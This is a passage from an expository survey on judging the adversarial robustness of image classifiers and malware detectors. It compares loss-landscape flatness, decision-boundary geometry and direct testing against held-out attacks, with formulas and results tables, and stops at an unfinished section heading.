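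They plotted the loss on attacked images along one filter-normalised random direction every 20 epochs. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they regenerated the attacked images for each altered network. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103. The gap between training and test robustness was small and the landscape very flat until then, but afterwards the gap widened and the landscape became steadily sharper. The peak came just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, so the schedule could have caused both changes. However, the same pattern appeared with schedules that lower the rate gradually, and also with two other network architectures, two other image datasets and a Euclidean limit on the attack.

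Wu, Xia and Wang then compared four training methods with 200 epochs of plain adversarial training. One was plain adversarial training stopped early. The others were TRADES, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on an image and on its attacked version, MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images, and RST, which adds unlabelled images with guessed labels. All four produced flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than the full 200 epochs, and the flatter the landscape, the smaller the gap.

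But the early-stopped model, which was the flattest of all, was not the most robust on test images. The reason is simple arithmetic:

$$\text{test robustness}=\text{training robustness}-\text{gap}.$$

Early stopping left the model with only about 60% robustness on the training images, so its robustness on test images was modest even though the gap between the two was small. Flatness indicates the size of this gap but not the level of training robustness. A model that had learned almost nothing could have a very flat landscape. The experiments also used the same attack method on training and test images, so the correlation concerns generalisation to new data. Stutz and colleagues later found a similar relationship with numerical measures of flatness, though they found flatness hard to judge by eye.

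A correlation doesn't show that making a model flatter would make it more robust. Wu, Xia and Wang tested this with a training method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which adds a second adversary that attacks the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v:\,\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\rho(\theta+v).$$

Here $\rho$ is the average worst-case loss over the training examples, and $v$ is a change to the weights whose size in each layer $l$ is at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights. For each batch, the procedure first generates attacked images. It then moves the weights a small distance in the direction that most increases the loss on those images and computes the usual training gradient there. Finally, it restores the original weights and applies the update to them. A model in a narrow minimum has a high loss at the shifted weights, so training pushes it towards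 flatter regions of the loss landscape. With the default settings, AWP adds about 8% to training time.

Wu, Xia and Wang also offer a theoretical reason to expect this to work. A PAC-Bayes bound, a standard kind of statistical guarantee for models with random noise in their weights, limits the expected error under attack to the sum of the training error under attack, the average rise in that error when noise $u$ moves the weights, and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. The middle part,

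$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(\theta+u)]-\rho(\theta),$$

is a measure of sharpness, and AWP reduces the worst-case rise, which is at least as large as the average. Because $\rho$ contains the true maximum over the feasible set, such a bound would cover every attack method that searches that set. In practice, training only has PGD's estimate of this maximum, so the guarantee no longer follows if PGD misses high peaks.

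In the experiments, AWP raised the best robustness on CIFAR-10 test images from 52.79% to 55.39% for the same architecture. Wu, Xia and Wang also tested a larger network against attacks not used in training. One was AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including one that uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack with accuracy under 20-step PGD, which is close to the training attack. Each cell gives the result without AWP and then with it, and the last column gives the difference in accuracy between the two attacks.

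| Training method | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.10 → 58.14 | 52.60 → 54.04 | 3.50 → 4.10 |
| TRADES | 56.33 → 59.27 | 53.08 → 56.17 | 3.25 → 3.10 |
| MART | 58.56 → 60.68 | 51.10 → 54.23 | 7.46 → 6.45 |
| Pre-training on other data | 57.37 → 61.40 | 54.92 → 57.39 | 2.45 → 4.01 |
| RST | 62.60 → 63.73 | 59.53 → 60.05 | 3.07 → 3.68 |

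AWP helped against AutoAttack in every row, by 0.5 to 3.1 points, which is the strongest evidence that seeking flatness improves robustness to new attack methods. But the drop in the last column shrank for two training methods and grew for three, whereas it should shrink if flatness makes robustness carry over better from one attack to another. AWP seems to have made the models more robust in general without making their performance against PGD a better guide to their performance against AutoAttack. All these attacks search the same feasible set, and Wu, Xia and Wang warn against overoptimism because their results only cover known limits on the attacker.

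They also showed that two models can have equally flat loss landscapes without being equally robust. Random changes to the weights during training flattened the landscape only when the changes were very large ($\gamma \geq 0.6$). At $\gamma=1$, the landscape was about as flat as AWP's at $\gamma=0.005$, but test robustness had fallen because such large changes prevented the network from learning to resist attacks even on its training images. AWP had a milder version of the same problem. Its landscape was flattest at $\gamma=0.02$, where training and test robustness were both lower than at smaller values of $\gamma$.

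### Flatness-seeking training in 2025 and 2026

AWP is now a common component of adversarial training. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) combines it with a new way of softening training labels, and *SAFE* (2026) applies it to brain-computer interfaces trained across several data holders. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a weight perturbation designed around the behaviour of individual layers to remedy catastrophic overfitting.

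Researchers still present flat plots as evidence of robustness, though the plots are not always comparable. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) includes a flatter loss surface around the weights as evidence for its new training method. The published formula divides each random direction by its own length but does not multiply by the size of the filters, so a difference in the scale of the weights could also make the surface look flatter. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGAT*, make a similar claim for a flat "adversarial loss landscape", but one of their two directions comes from a PGD attack on the input. Their plot apparently shows how the loss changes with the input, a property that adversarial training improves directly.

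Some recent experiments weaken the case for linking a flat training landscape to good behaviour on new data. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares two ways of seeking flatness on CIFAR-100, a 100-class photograph dataset. One adds random noise to the weights during training. The other, sharpness-aware minimisation, uses worst-case weight changes, as AWP does, but on unaltered images. With moderate noise, the first method gave a flatter landscape on the training data than any sharpness-aware model, but two of the sharpness-aware models were flatter on the test data. These experiments involved noisy weights and no adversary, but the result is a reason for caution about Huang and colleagues' plots, which use only training data.

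Yoo and Yoon measured both flatness and robustness to attack in networks trained on randomly modified images without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, three of the five modification schemes gave flatter models than ordinary training on all three flatness measures. These models made far fewer errors on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, with error rates between 10.57% and 19.65%, compared with 30.54% for ordinary training. They were also somewhat more robust to PGD with a Euclidean limit, where error fell from 77.67% to between 65.24% and 76.30%, but not to PGD with a limit on each pixel, where error rose from 98.48% to more than 99%.

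Walter and colleagues' analysis suggests why flatness can mislead. For a single input, their measure of sharpness in the last layer is

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\;\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)\;\sum_i\phi_i^2,$$

where $w$ is the last layer's weights, $\hat y_j$ is the probability the model assigns to class $j$, and $\phi_i$ are the features that the earlier layers pass on. With two classes, the middle factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. It makes no difference whether that class is the correct one. Walter and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks often carry inputs through a sharp region into a large flat one, where the model is confidently wrong. A flat surface is therefore only reassuring if it is also low.

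They conclude that flatness implies robustness close to each input but not further away. This is a serious limitation for malware detection, where an attacker can add any number of imports. Adding $k$ imports moves a file's vector a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{k}$, so BCA, which makes at most 50 additions, moves it by no more than about 7. An attacker who adds 10,000 imports moves it by 100.

Opazo disputes even the local guarantee in the form that Walter and colleagues gave it. They assumed that at a minimum of the average loss, only curvature matters for small changes. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, 1, two of them labelled class 1 and the third class 0. The best model gives class 1 a probability of two thirds. The three gradients then cancel on average, but none of them is zero. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example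 by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the published expression allows. Opazo's corrected bound on the rise in loss for one example is

$$\|\Delta\|\,\|g\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is a change in the features, $g$ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to them, and $D$ is the largest distance between the last-layer weights of any two classes. For small changes the first term dominates. It measures how steep the loss is at one particular input, which a plot of average loss around the weights does not show.

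## The view that the position of attacked inputs relative to the decision boundary is more telling

An attacker can change the file that a detector examines, but not the detector's weights. It therefore seems natural to judge whether a held-out attack will succeed by looking at how far the attacked inputs are from the decision boundary in input space.

A simple bound makes this case precise. Let the margin $q(x)$ be the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so that the decision boundary is where $q(x)=0$. If the margin can change by at most $K$ per unit of Euclidean distance, an attacker has to move the input by at least

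$$\frac{q(x)}{K}$$

to change the model's answer. With a margin of 3 and $K=6$, no change smaller than 0.5 can succeed. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds a detector of attacked inputs on this relationship, because it holds for every attack method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

The bound is much weaker for malware, since nothing limits how much the attacker can change a file. The margin has to exceed $K$ to rule out an attack that adds even one import. Adding 10,000 imports moves the file's vector by 100, so the margin has to exceed $100K$ to rule that out.

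Experimental evidence also supports looking at inputs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and about 90% accuracy on unaltered images, one trained ordinarily and the other with PGD. Under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8/255, the first classified 0.0% of images correctly and the second 44.71%. Plots of the loss against changes in the weights showed wide, flat basins for both networks, with no obvious difference. When they plotted the loss against changes in the input instead, the ordinarily trained network had a deep, narrow pit around the original image, while the PGD-trained network had a much wider and flatter basin.

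This comparison is weaker evidence against the flatness view than it seems. Yu and colleagues followed Li and colleagues' settings and apparently used unaltered images for the weight plots, whereas Wu, Xia and Wang used attacked images and found a relationship with robustness. The comparison is also between an undefended network and a hardened one, but a developer usually needs to tell a good hardened model from a bad one.

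### The loss around a single input

The simplest picture of input space is a loss progression plot, which shows the loss on one input after each step of an attack. Mądry and colleagues plotted 20 PGD runs per image, each from a random starting point. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off, at a much lower value on adversarially trained networks than on undefended ones.

Huang and colleagues made similar plots for malicious files. Each of the four in-house attacks produced a high loss on the undefended detector and a far lower loss on the detector hardened with that attack. In the plot for the rFGSM model, the rFGSM attack raises the loss, but the changes are too small to pass the rounding threshold, so rounding undoes them and the attack fails. This failure may be partly due to the crude rounding, since Jafari and Shameli-Sendi broke an rFGSM-hardened detector much more often with a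 more careful scheme.

These plots would not have revealed the problem with the BCA model, because they show each hardened detector only against the attack used to train it, and the BCA model does as well as the others against that attack.

A loss histogram plots the final losses from many starting points. Huang and colleagues ran all four attacks against each model from 200 random points in the feasible set of one malicious file. The losses stayed very close to zero for the dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA models, but the BCA model resisted only BCA. The histograms therefore identified the worst of the hardened models before Huang and colleagues drew any landscape or map.

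Held-out attacks were needed to reveal the weakness, because a histogram of BCA losses alone would have been reassuring. A single file also gives little evidence of how common a weakness is. The BGA model's histogram looks safe, yet the dFGSM attack gets 39.6% of test files past that model, so a randomly chosen file would miss the problem about three times in five. The random starting points may be unrealistic too. If Huang and colleagues drew them uniformly from the feasible set, a typical one had more than 11,000 added imports.

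### Slope and curvature around an input

Yu and colleagues wanted a number that would indicate robustness without requiring any attacks. They replaced the loss with the margin because the loss hardly changes once a model is confident. In their ten-class example, raising the margin from −1 to 0 lowers the loss from 3.23 to 2.30, while raising it from 7 to 8 leaves the loss at about 0.01. A plot of the margin, which they call a decision surface, does not flatten out in this way and shows the boundary as the contour at zero.

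They drew decision surfaces for an undefended network along a random direction and along the directions of three gradient-based attacks. The boundary was far away in the random direction, but in the attack directions the margin fell steeply and the boundary was sometimes less than one brightness step away. They concluded that the attacks all exploit the same geometry to cross the boundary by the shortest route. That clearly isn't true of the hardened malware detectors, where the BCA model blocks one attack and leaves the others almost unaffected, so measuring the geometry once can't be assumed to cover untested attacks.

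Their indicator comes from approximating the margin near an input. For a small change $\delta$,

$$q(x+\delta)\approx q(x)+J\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}H\delta,$$

where $J$ lists the slopes of the margin with respect to each pixel and the matrix $H$ describes its curvature. The answer cannot change as long as the last two terms together stay smaller than $q(x)$ in size. With a pixel limit of $\varepsilon$, the slope term is at most $\varepsilon\|J\|_1$, where $\|J\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Small slopes and small curvature therefore suggest a robust model, and Yu and colleagues propose the average size of both as the indicator.

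On 100 MNIST test images, $\|J\|_1$ averaged about 500 for an undefended network and 50 for Mądry and colleagues' hardened one. Average curvature was 1.26 for the undefended network and 0.53 for the hardened one. The hardened network's decision surface was flat around the original image out to about the training limit of 0.3, where it began to fall away. The protection seems to end roughly at the limit of the training attack, so it may not extend to new feasible sets.

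However, the indicator has a flaw similar to the scaling problem in weight landscapes. Dividing all of a model's class scores by ten leaves every prediction and the decision boundary unchanged, but makes the slopes and curvature ten times smaller. The model would look far more robust without being any harder to attack. The derivation avoids this problem by comparing the slopes with $q(x)$, but the indicator leaves $q(x)$ out.

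Yu and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on the slopes and no attacked images, so every attack in their tests was held out. With a pixel limit of 3/255 on CIFAR-10, their network kept 54.6% accuracy against a multi-step version of FGSM and 53.7% against Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack. An undefended network scored below 1% on both, and PGD training reached 64.2% and 62.9%. With a limit of 9/255, the penalty gave only about 20% on each attack, compared with about 41% for PGD training. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to their approximation, which holds only close to the input. All these attacks depend on gradients, which the penalty makes smaller, so some of the apparent robustness could be gradient masking.

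Their MNIST results also cast doubt on the indicator itself. Compared with an undefended network, the penalty reduced the slopes tenfold and the curvature threefold, about as much as PGD training did. Yet with a pixel limit of 0.3, the penalised network's accuracy fell to 26.7% under the multi-step attack, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept about 88% under all known attacks. The two comparisons may not use the same undefended baseline, but a reliable indicator should not give such similar values for networks that differ so much in robustness.

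### Distance to the boundary

Slopes are only a proxy for the distance to the boundary, which researchers can also estimate directly. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) moved from an image in a random direction in small steps until the model's prediction changed. They repeated this in 1,000 directions for each CIFAR-10 image and 1,568 for each MNIST image, and recorded the distance and the new class each time.

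PGD training moved the boundaries further from unaltered images on CIFAR-10 but closer to them on MNIST, even though it made the MNIST model far more robust to FGSM. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarial training on MNIST nearly doubled the average distance, but that figure is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary. Both results can be right, because training can push away the nearest part of the boundary, which is the only part that matters to an attacker, while bringing the boundary closer in a typical direction.

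He and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise attacked images from the distances to surrounding decision boundaries and the classes beyond them, and tested whether what it learned from one attack applied to another. One of their attacks stops just past the boundary. Another, OptMargin, looks for adversarial examples that remain misclassified after small random changes, so they sit further inside the wrong region. On an undefended MNIST model, the network, when trained on the first attack, missed 1.0% of that attack's examples but 74.1% of OptMargin's. The surroundings of attacked inputs evidently depend a great deal on the attack.

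Distance to the boundary can still show that a defence has achieved very little. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that adversarial training did not significantly move the boundary, so the models remained vulnerable to adversarial examples built on a different model. In *Not So Robust After All* (2023), a CIFAR-10 model trained to be robust within an $\ell_\infty$ ball had a mean distance to the boundary smaller than the $\varepsilon$ used in training. For at least some images, the perturbations allowed in training therefore still included adversarial ones.

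Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, provide the most detailed measurements so far. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the model's answer, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions. They also sampled random directions between these 50 to see whether the boundary stayed close there.

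The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. An attacker therefore has many independent ways to make an undefended network give a wrong answer. The table shows the accuracy of an undefended and a hardened network after changes of a given Euclidean length, along the first direction found and the tenth.

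| Length of change | Undefended, 1st direction (%) | Undefended, 10th (%) | Hardened, 1st direction (%) | Hardened, 10th (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.91 | 10.48 | 79.93 | 90.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.33 | 73.57 |

These figures suggest a geometric reason why hardening against one attack can fail against another. If a small change in any of ten perpendicular directions crosses the boundary, training against a weak attack may move the boundary away in only one of them. In this case, adversarial training also moved it away in most of the other directions, at least far enough to block short changes. It also made the boundary itself flatter in input space, which is different from flattening the loss landscape. Near a flat boundary, the distance in one direction is a better guide to the distance in neighbouring ones, so we should be able to infer more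 from a single attack about what others could achieve.

Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy on unaltered images did. They also compared two hardened networks, and the more robust one had more distant boundaries. Robust accuracy at a limit $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose nearest boundary is further away than $\varepsilon$, so it measures the same property as boundary distance, but on a coarser scale. The agreement between the two is therefore not independent evidence.

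The difficulty is that nobody can compute the nearest distance exactly for a large network. If a search finds a misclassified input $x'$, the true distance $d(x)$ satisfies only

$$d(x)\le\|x'-x\|,$$

and a weak search overestimates the distance just as a weak attack overestimates robustness. Measuring distance with the training attack would thus bring back the original problem. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) adds that distance identifies vulnerable inputs in robust models but has little interpretive value in brittle ones. That is awkward for a diagnostic whose purpose is to tell the two apart.

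### A map of the malware detectors' decisions

To see how a detector treats many files at once, Huang and colleagues used a self-organising map, which arranges high-dimensional data on a flat grid. Their grid has 50 by 50 units, and each unit stores a vector with one value for each of the 22,761 features. In the textbook version of the training procedure, the algorithm takes a file $x$, finds the unit with the closest vector, and updates every unit $j$ by

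$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\eta\,h_j\,(x-w_j).$$

Here $w_j$ is the unit's vector, $\eta$ sets the size of the update, and $h_j$ is largest for the closest unit and shrinks with distance from it on the grid. Suppose the file is $[1,0,1]$ and the closest unit has the vector $(0.8,\,0.2,\,0.6)$. With $\eta h_j=0.5$, the vector becomes $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0.8)$. Since neighbouring units move together, they end up with similar vectors, and similar files land near each other on the grid. This stage does not use the detector.

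Huang and colleagues trained each map for 25 epochs on 1,000 files of each type. As with the landscapes, each hardened model has an own-attack map, trained on 3,000 files, and a pooled-attack map, trained on 6,000. They fed each unit's vector to the detector and coloured the unit by the predicted probability that the input was benign, from white for low to dark red for high. They then marked each file at the unit with the closest vector. A unit's vector is usually a blend of several files, so the colour under a mark can differ from the detector's output for the file itself.

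When each hardened model is mapped with the attack used to train it, the models rank in the same order as in the published results. Huang and colleagues counted one attacked file near the boundary for the rFGSM model, around three for BGA and around seven for dFGSM. For the BCA model, attacked files lay inside regions that the detector classified as benign with medium to high confidence. The table compares these observations with the evasion rates from Al-Dujaili and colleagues, where the held-out average includes Grosse's attack.

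| Model | Attacked files on the own-attack map | Evasion under training attack (%) | Average held-out evasion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 1 near the boundary | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| BGA | about 3 near the boundary | 7.6 | 34.2 |
| dFGSM | about 7 near the boundary | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| BCA | inside benign regions | 7.9 | 97.4 |

This is the malware study's best result for the boundary view. A developer could draw these maps without knowing any held-out attack, and would get a clear warning about the BCA model that its evasion rate under the training attack does not provide. The maps also rank the other three models, which the own-attack landscapes could not do. Huang and colleagues cautiously conclude that the position of attacked files relative to the boundary is more strongly associated with robustness than the shape of the loss landscape is.

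The ranking of the three better models is weak evidence, however. The counts are tiny compared with the 1,000 attacked files on each map, and Huang and colleagues do not define how close to the boundary a file must be to count. If the counts vary as rare events usually do, the difference between three and seven could easily be chance. A random ordering of three models would match the published one one time in six. The maps also place BGA ahead of dFGSM, which agrees with the average held-out evasion rate only if that average includes Grosse's attack.

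The warning about the BCA model is more impressive, but also puzzling. That detector catches 92.1% of BCA-attacked test files, and the BGA model catches 92.4% under its own attack, so the two maps should look much alike if the colours reflect how the detectors classify the files themselves. One possible explanation, which Huang and colleagues do not discuss, is that the blended vectors test the detector on unfamiliar inputs. A detector that has learned to recognise only the narrow range of files BCA produces might well classify a blend of them as benign. The map would then reveal a real weakness without showing where the attacked files lie.

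The pooled-attack maps use the same grid for all the models, so only the colours differ. For the undefended model, most attacked files lie deep in benign regions, and the BCA model's map looks very similar. For the more robust models, the confidently benign regions are smaller, and the attacked files from all four methods fall in confidently malicious regions.

Shrinking benign regions can be a sign of robustness, but also of a detector that raises more false alarms. The rFGSM model classifies 11.8% of benign test files as malicious, compared with 8.2% for both the undefended and the BGA models. A detector that classified every file as malicious would have no boundary, and every attacked file would be classified correctly. The position of the attacked files therefore means little unless the benign files on the same map are also on their correct side of the boundary.

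## The view that only tests on held-out attacks answer the question

The case for direct testing starts from the fact that nobody could have judged Huang and colleagues' landscapes and maps without Al-Dujaili and colleagues' evasion rates. A landscape or decision map is at best a proxy for how often a model fails against attacks absent from its training, which researchers can measure directly by running such attacks and counting the failures.

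The proxy doesn't clearly take less computation, either. One of Huang and colleagues' landscapes takes 289 loss computations per file, while a 50-step attack takes about 50 gradient computations, perhaps equivalent to 100 to 150 loss computations. On this view, pictures are still useful, but only for displaying measured results.

### Cross-attack matrices

A cross-attack matrix, such as the malware evasion table, has a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack, with the accuracy or evasion rate in each cell. A poor result on the diagonal, where the two attacks are the same, means that the hardening failed even against the training attack, but a good result there doesn't show how well the model resists other attacks. Comparing models within a column helps account for differences in attack strength. If even the undefended model does well in a column, the attack is weak,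 and a hardened model's good result there means little.

A developer deploys one model, so only that model's row matters. Averaging the row is a mistake if attackers can choose which attack to use. Suppose a model blocks four attacks completely and a fifth always succeeds. Its average accuracy is 80%, but an attacker who has all five can use the fifth and succeed every time, as the worst column shows.

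Even the worst column can be too optimistic, because different inputs may be vulnerable to different attacks. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another on the other half, each column shows 50%, yet an attacker who tries both on every image never fails. Union accuracy allows for this by counting an input as correct only if the model withstands every tested attack on it. For a set $T$ of tested attacks, where $a_A$ is the accuracy under attack $A$,

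$$\text{accuracy under all possible attacks}\;\le\;\text{union accuracy}\;\le\;\min_{A\in T}a_A\;\le\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{A\in T}a_A.$$

A model's accuracy can differ greatly from one attack to another. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 model to resist PGD with a Euclidean limit. The model kept 69.70% accuracy against attacks within that limit, 28.41% against pixel-bounded attacks, 44.94% against ReColor, which shifts an image's colours, and 2.08% against StAdv, which warps the image slightly. These figures average 36.28%, but the union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks, is 1.24%.

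The worst column has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on how large a change each attack is allowed to make. An attack that can turn a photograph into noise will reduce every model to guessing, so the worst column will be equally bad for all of them.

### Robustness curves

A cell in a matrix describes one size of change. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend plotting all sizes at once. For a classifier $f$ and a distance $d$, their robustness curve is

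$$R(\varepsilon)=P\big(\text{there is an }x'\text{ with }d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\text{ and }f(x')\ne y\big),$$

the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified by moving them no further than $\varepsilon$. Accuracy under attack is $1-R(\varepsilon)$, so it makes no difference which of the two a researcher plots. At $\varepsilon=0$ the curve gives the ordinary error rate, and from there it can only rise. Since accuracy under attack reflects distance to the decision boundary, somebody who holds the boundary view could accept this picture too, and it covers a whole test set where a decision map marks the position of individual files.

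When two models' curves cross, which model is more robust depends on the perturbation limit. In a toy example from Risse and colleagues, one classifier errs on half of the inputs at both $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, while another errs on none at $\varepsilon$ and on all of them at $2\varepsilon$. They also prove that for any two disjoint sets of limits, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that the first is more robust at every limit in one set and the second is more robust at every limit in the other.

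The ranking of real models can also change with the size of the attack. Risse and colleagues compared four methods of hardening a small CIFAR-10 network against attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set limit. Plain adversarial training had the lowest error at a limit of 1/255 (38%), but came third at 4/255 (68%) and last at 8/255 (92%). A method that trains on a "robust loss" went from third place to first, with errors of 43%, 57% and 73%. Researchers normally use limits in this range for CIFAR-10, so they could make either method look better by reporting only one limit. Risse and colleagues also surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences and found that 12 reported results for a single limit.

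The shape of a curve can also hint at overfitting. For two networks hardened with a limit of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a similar set of clothing images, the slope changed at about 0.1. Training may have pushed the boundary only just past the limit. A developer could check for this with the training attack alone, by extending its search beyond that limit.

But a curve describes only one kind of change. Curves for different distances can have different shapes, and two curves may cross under one distance and not under another. The attacks also give only a lower bound on the true error, as does any measurement that relies on a search.

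### ImageNet-UA and the UAR score

Kang and colleagues designed the ImageNet-UA suite to test many kinds of change at many sizes. The original version has six test attacks. The $L_1$ attack limits the sum of all the pixel changes, Elastic warps the image, and JPEG changes the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression stores. Fog, Snow and Gabor cover parts of the image with mist, snowflakes or striped noise, in patterns that the attacker optimises.

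To make the columns comparable, Kang and colleagues measure each result against what a defender who knew the attack could have achieved. For an attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon$, the adversarial training accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$, is the best accuracy that they obtained by training against $A$ itself. The Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR) of a model $M$ is then

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

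If a model averages 30% accuracy over the six sizes and specially trained models average 60%, its UAR is 50. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as if its developer had known the attack in advance. Since Kang and colleagues publish the specially trained models' accuracies, scoring a model against an attack takes six tests and no further training.

The attack sizes start where a specially hardened model still does about as well as an ordinary model does on unaltered images. They stop where its accuracy drops below 25% or the images begin to confuse people. A narrower range can mislead. One model hardened with a Euclidean limit seemed to resist the Elastic attack at small sizes, but tests at larger sizes showed that it did not.

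Kang and colleagues hardened 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them against the six attacks in the suite plus the usual pixel-bounded ($L_\infty$) and Euclidean ($L_2$) attacks. The table shows the results as they raised the pixel limit used in training. The last column, mUAR, averages UAR over the six attacks in the suite.

| Pixel limit in training (out of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | UAR, pixel-bounded attack | mUAR |
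|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a limit of 4, robustness to the training attack and robustness to the other attacks rise together. Beyond 8 they diverge, and a developer who tested only with pixel-bounded attacks would choose a limit of 16, believing it was an improvement. The drop in accuracy on unaltered images doesn't seem to be the main reason for the divergence. A model trained with a large Euclidean limit scored only 68.3% on unaltered images but had an mUAR of 50.5, close to the best that Euclidean training achieved (50.7). Training against both kinds of attack at once took twice the computation and raised the best mUAR to only 50.9. Models trained against the same attack used in the test usually scored above 80, and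 often above 90.

Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, in a later version of the paper with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author. Each attack uses hidden variables $\delta$ to turn an image $x$ into an altered image $A(x,\delta)$, and PGD searches over $\delta$ instead of the pixels. In the Wood attack, for instance, $\delta$ shapes a pattern of rings laid over the image. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight core attacks at a medium size, which they checked with a study of human viewers. The table gives UA2 and the worst of the eight results for some of their models.

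| Model | Pixel-bounded attack, 4/255 (%) | UA2 (%) | Worst core attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, hardened, pixel limit | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, hardened, Euclidean limit | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-base, hardened, pixel limit | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

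The usual pixel-bounded test gives some information about the other columns, but not enough to choose a model by. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails the test completely, yet its UA2 is almost double that of a hardened ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-V2-large is also a more modern network with more training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardening. When the architecture stays the same, hardening raises UA2 a good deal, and Kang and colleagues found that pixel-bounded robustness and UA2 were correlated across all their models.

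The last column shows that even here, an average can hide very low accuracy on individual attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0% accuracy under the JPEG attack. Euclidean hardening raises ResNet-50's average, but the model's accuracy is only 0.3% under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. DINOv2, which was trained at large scale without labels, ranks first on both measures.

### Comparing attacks of different sizes

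In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan tested hardened CIFAR-10 models against FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, using several kinds of limit on the size of the perturbation. A ResNet-50 hardened with a Euclidean limit classified 91% of unaltered images correctly, 75% under PGD with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, and 54% under PGD with a pixel limit of 0.025 (about 6/255). A second model, hardened with a pixel limit, classified 68.3% correctly under the same pixel-limited attack.

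They also tested a different kind of defence, which uses a hardened model to rebuild the training images so that, in theory, only features that an attacker can't easily manipulate remain. A new model is then trained on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. Under the pixel-bounded attack, the two models trained this way kept only 16.8% and 15.5%. Garaev and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated pixel-bounded attacks, which look similar to Euclidean ones but are much harder to resist.

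Some of this difference comes from the attack sizes they chose. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so moving each one by 0.025 moves the image a Euclidean distance of $0.025\sqrt{3072}\approx1.39$, nearly three times the Euclidean limit of 0.5. They also tested a pixel limit of 0.25, about eight times the usual one, and PGD reduced the accuracy of both hardened models to about 5 or 6%. That result is weak evidence about whether the hardening carried over, because few defences could be expected to survive a change that large.

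At the other extreme, the models lost no accuracy under attacks with an $L_1$ limit of 0.5, which Garaev and colleagues count as resistance to an unseen attack. But every change within that limit is also within a Euclidean limit of 0.5, so this attacker has strictly fewer options than the Euclidean one. Such relations are a useful check on any cross-attack matrix. If one feasible set contains another, true accuracy on the larger set can't be higher, so a table that shows otherwise includes a weak attack or uses an inconsistent scale. Their results for a third network, InceptionV3, fail this check because accuracy is 83% under one-step FGSM at a Euclidean limit of 0.25 but 90.3% under 100-step PGD at a limit of 45.

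### Attacks that arrive one after another

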